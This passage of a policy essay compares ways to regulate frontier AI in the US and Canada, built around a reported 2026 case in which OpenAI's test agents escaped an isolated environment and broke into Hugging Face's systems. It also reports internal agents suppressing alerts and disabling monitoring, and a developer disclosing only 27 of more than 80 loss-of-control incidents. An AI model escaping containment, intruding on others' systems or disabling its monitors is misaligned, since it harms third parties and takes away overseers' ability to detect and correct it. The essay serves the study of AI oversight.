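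Everyone would then depend on that office's diligence. This design also allows the most forum shopping, because a developer might move its headquarters to a state with a weaker law.

#### A national regulator with state co-enforcement

A national body could write the rules, test the models and halt them, while state officials could also sue developers who broke the rules. This design would concentrate scarce experts in one place and still let states act if the national regulator did nothing. The FRONTIER Act is close to this design.

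However, states could enforce only the rules the national body had written, so if a rule were weak, every state would be left with it. The right to sue would also mean little if the national government could take over every case, as the FRONTIER Act would largely allow. Canada could build a version of this design, because its courts let Parliament delegate the administration of a federal law to provincial officials, though not its power to legislate.

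#### Mutual recognition of filings

A developer could file its safety framework or incident report once, and other regulators would accept the filing as if it had been made to them. Canada's securities regulators have had a similar arrangement, called the passport system, since 2008. A company that wants to sell shares across the country deals with its principal regulator, and that regulator's approval counts in the other participating provinces. Ontario never formally joined, but the others accept its decisions.

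This removes duplicate paperwork, and each regulator could still keep its power to investigate. But it does not address access, speed or the power to halt. It could also make regulators less careful, because each might assume the office receiving the filing had read it properly.

#### A single national regulator

One body could do all the oversight, as the European Commission largely does for general-purpose models in the EU. A national body could also act fast. No joint investigation has moved nearly as fast as the US government did when it took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market.

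The main objection is Landau's point about redundancy: if the only regulator is slow, underfunded or politically captured, nobody else can step in.

### The Hugging Face break-in under three designs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Toner (2026), who used to sit on OpenAI's board, called it a turning point. The public record shows how slowly information reached anyone outside the two companies:

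- **May:** OpenAI detected irregular activity, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion. The company had reported it to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible.
- **July 21:** OpenAI announced that its own agents had done it.
- **August 10:** Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported.

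The victim had told the public about the attack but could not name its source for five days. A regulator that received reports from both companies could have matched them, but California's frontier law did not require OpenAI to send one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the incident fell outside the state's rules on disclosure and enforcement.

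Suppose a similar break-in happened in the United States under each of the first three designs.

| | Joint teams under separate laws | Lead authority (California) | National regulator with state co-enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it? | Each state with a frontier law, if the incident meets its definition | California, which informs the others | The national regulator, which informs participating states |
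| When? | By each state's own deadline | By California's deadline | By one national deadline |
| Who investigates? | A joint team, once the states have agreed to form one | California | The national regulator, though states may also sue |
| Who can order a halt? | Each state's regulator or courts, under its own law | California, where the developer is based | The national regulator, everywhere |
| Where does it fail? | Nobody has to act first | One state's mistake binds or misleads the rest | A narrow national definition keeps every government uninformed |

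The actual response resembled the joint-team design, but the regulators did not form a joint team. The fifteen Republican attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August argued that it may have broken state and federal laws on consumer protection and data privacy. They also told the company to protect employees who reported wrongdoing, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They demanded that OpenAI halt the tests, but had no court order to back the demand. California investigated separately.

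Under a lead authority, Snow's conclusion would have mattered far more. If the other states had agreed to rely on California, its view that the break-in was not reportable could have settled the question for all of them. The EU's version has some protection against this because other authorities can object to a draft decision, but only in cases they know about.

A national regulator would have had the best chance of stopping the tests quickly, but only if the legal trigger for intervening had been met. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the trigger would be an imminent catastrophic risk. An analysis of SB 53 for the California Assembly describes catastrophic risk as harm causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets. That is serious for Hugging Face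 but far below the threshold, so a regulator with the power to halt a model might have been unable to use that power.

#### The definition matters more than the design

All three designs fail if the law doesn't require developers to report what happens during their own tests. Mission Local explains that SB 53's reporting duty covers a limited set of incidents outside an evaluation. The Office of Emergency Services said the law does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable as a general policy, but it excluded what may have been the most important AI incident of the year.

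In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin describes it as the first major developer to request changes to a law it had once opposed. Its proposal would cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face case, but it may be too narrow. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The definition would probably exclude that behaviour because no outside company was involved, even though a regulator would want such an early warning.

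The computing thresholds in frontier AI laws can also miss risky models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's models fell below SB 53's threshold, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. Starting in 2027, the California Department of Technology must report every year on whether the thresholds still make sense.

In Canada, the federal privacy commissioner might have learned of the break-in from Hugging Face rather than from OpenAI, which had lost control of the agents. PIPEDA requires an organization to report a breach involving personal information under its control if the breach creates a real risk of significant harm. Hugging Face might therefore have had to report the break-in if the datasets contained personal information about Canadians. OpenAI would have had no such duty because the stolen data was not its own.

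#### What outsiders were able to check

OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their report is the most detailed independent account of the agents' behaviour. However, Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, even though the company had noticed problems in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the failures. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the report did a good job but left out OpenAI's organizational failures.

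The privacy commissioners faced a milder form of the same problem when OpenAI denied them access to its systems. An official with a legal right of access would not need to accept the company's terms, whichever of the five designs gave them that right.

### What California did

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on November 16, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In the complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

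The legal grounds that Xinhua lists do not include SB 53. Bonta relied on two older laws:

- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, it admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.
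- **Public nuisance.** This covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure and the public.

The nuisance claim could fill part of the gap in consumer law because it does not require anyone to have been deceived, but it is the less certain of the two claims. California's courts made paint companies pay for the dangers of lead paint on this theory, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim over opioids in 2021. Other states that copied Bonta's suit might get different results.

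The financial penalties could be small. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, which could make the total far higher. The state's requests for binding orders and for OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations matter more.

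OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found. Constantin's report that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes supports his point. But his response does not address the claim about 80 incidents and 27 disclosures, which concerns what OpenAI told the public.

In these months, OpenAI's work stopped only when the company itself paused it. AFP's *OpenAI to launch new model with 'stronger safeguards' after hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks in the summer. Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that by the end of September the company had paused training of its latest models while it reviewed further incidents. No regulator seems to have ordered either pause, so OpenAI decided when each began and ended.

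In 2025 California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office also helped clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in return for a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The agreement is stronger than a voluntary promise, but it applies only to OpenAI, and a state could not count on every developer needing its approval for a restructuring.

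SB 53 may still matter, because it penalizes developers that break their own published frameworks. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released new models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

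### One national body or several?

Officials who favour shared oversight mostly cite Congress's record. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because of its earlier gridlock on data protection and AI. His office is also building its own AI expertise, so states can hire technical staff, although California can afford more than most.

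Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way for developers to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier bill, called the veto a mistake. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

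Nobody can test that claim now, and the shutdown mechanism would have belonged to the company, not the state. The audits are the more convincing part, because an auditor examining OpenAI's controls in early 2026 might have found the weakness before the agents did. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which is an advantage of state law only if the legislature makes those updates.

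The case for a national body comes partly from people who opposed SB 1047. Eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto it, calling the dangers hypothetical. One of them, Ro Khanna, told Mission Local he had no regrets. He blames the incident on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for reaching goals, and wants a federal AI Safety Institute with power to regulate it. The scholars Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argued in the legal publication Lawfare in 2025 that Congress should override state rules on model development, because legislators had introduced about a thousand AI bills and the models serve one national market.

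Khanna's proposal is attractive on technical grounds, since fifty states could not each supervise how developers train models. But Congress has not created such a body, although SB 1047's opponents in Congress offered federal action as the alternative two years before the break-in. Frazier and Thierer's argument applies better to rules about training than to enforcement. One national rule can have several enforcers, and California's suit is a good reason not to rely on a single one.

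The same division would suit Canada. Parliament could make a federal regulator responsible for testing models and handling confidential information, and give it the power to halt a model, while the provinces kept enforcing their own privacy and consumer laws. The federal regulator could stop a company from offering a model in Canada, but it could hardly stop a test on computers in the United States.

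Canada has so far relied on diplomacy for that part of the problem. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said in September that the country was "advocating alongside our partners" on AI safety (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). In November the government signed a declaration on AI safety and security with other countries and developers including OpenAI and Anthropic (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Parliament could get more from the same companies by statute, for example by requiring any frontier developer with Canadian customers to send Ottawa the incident reports it already sends to California.
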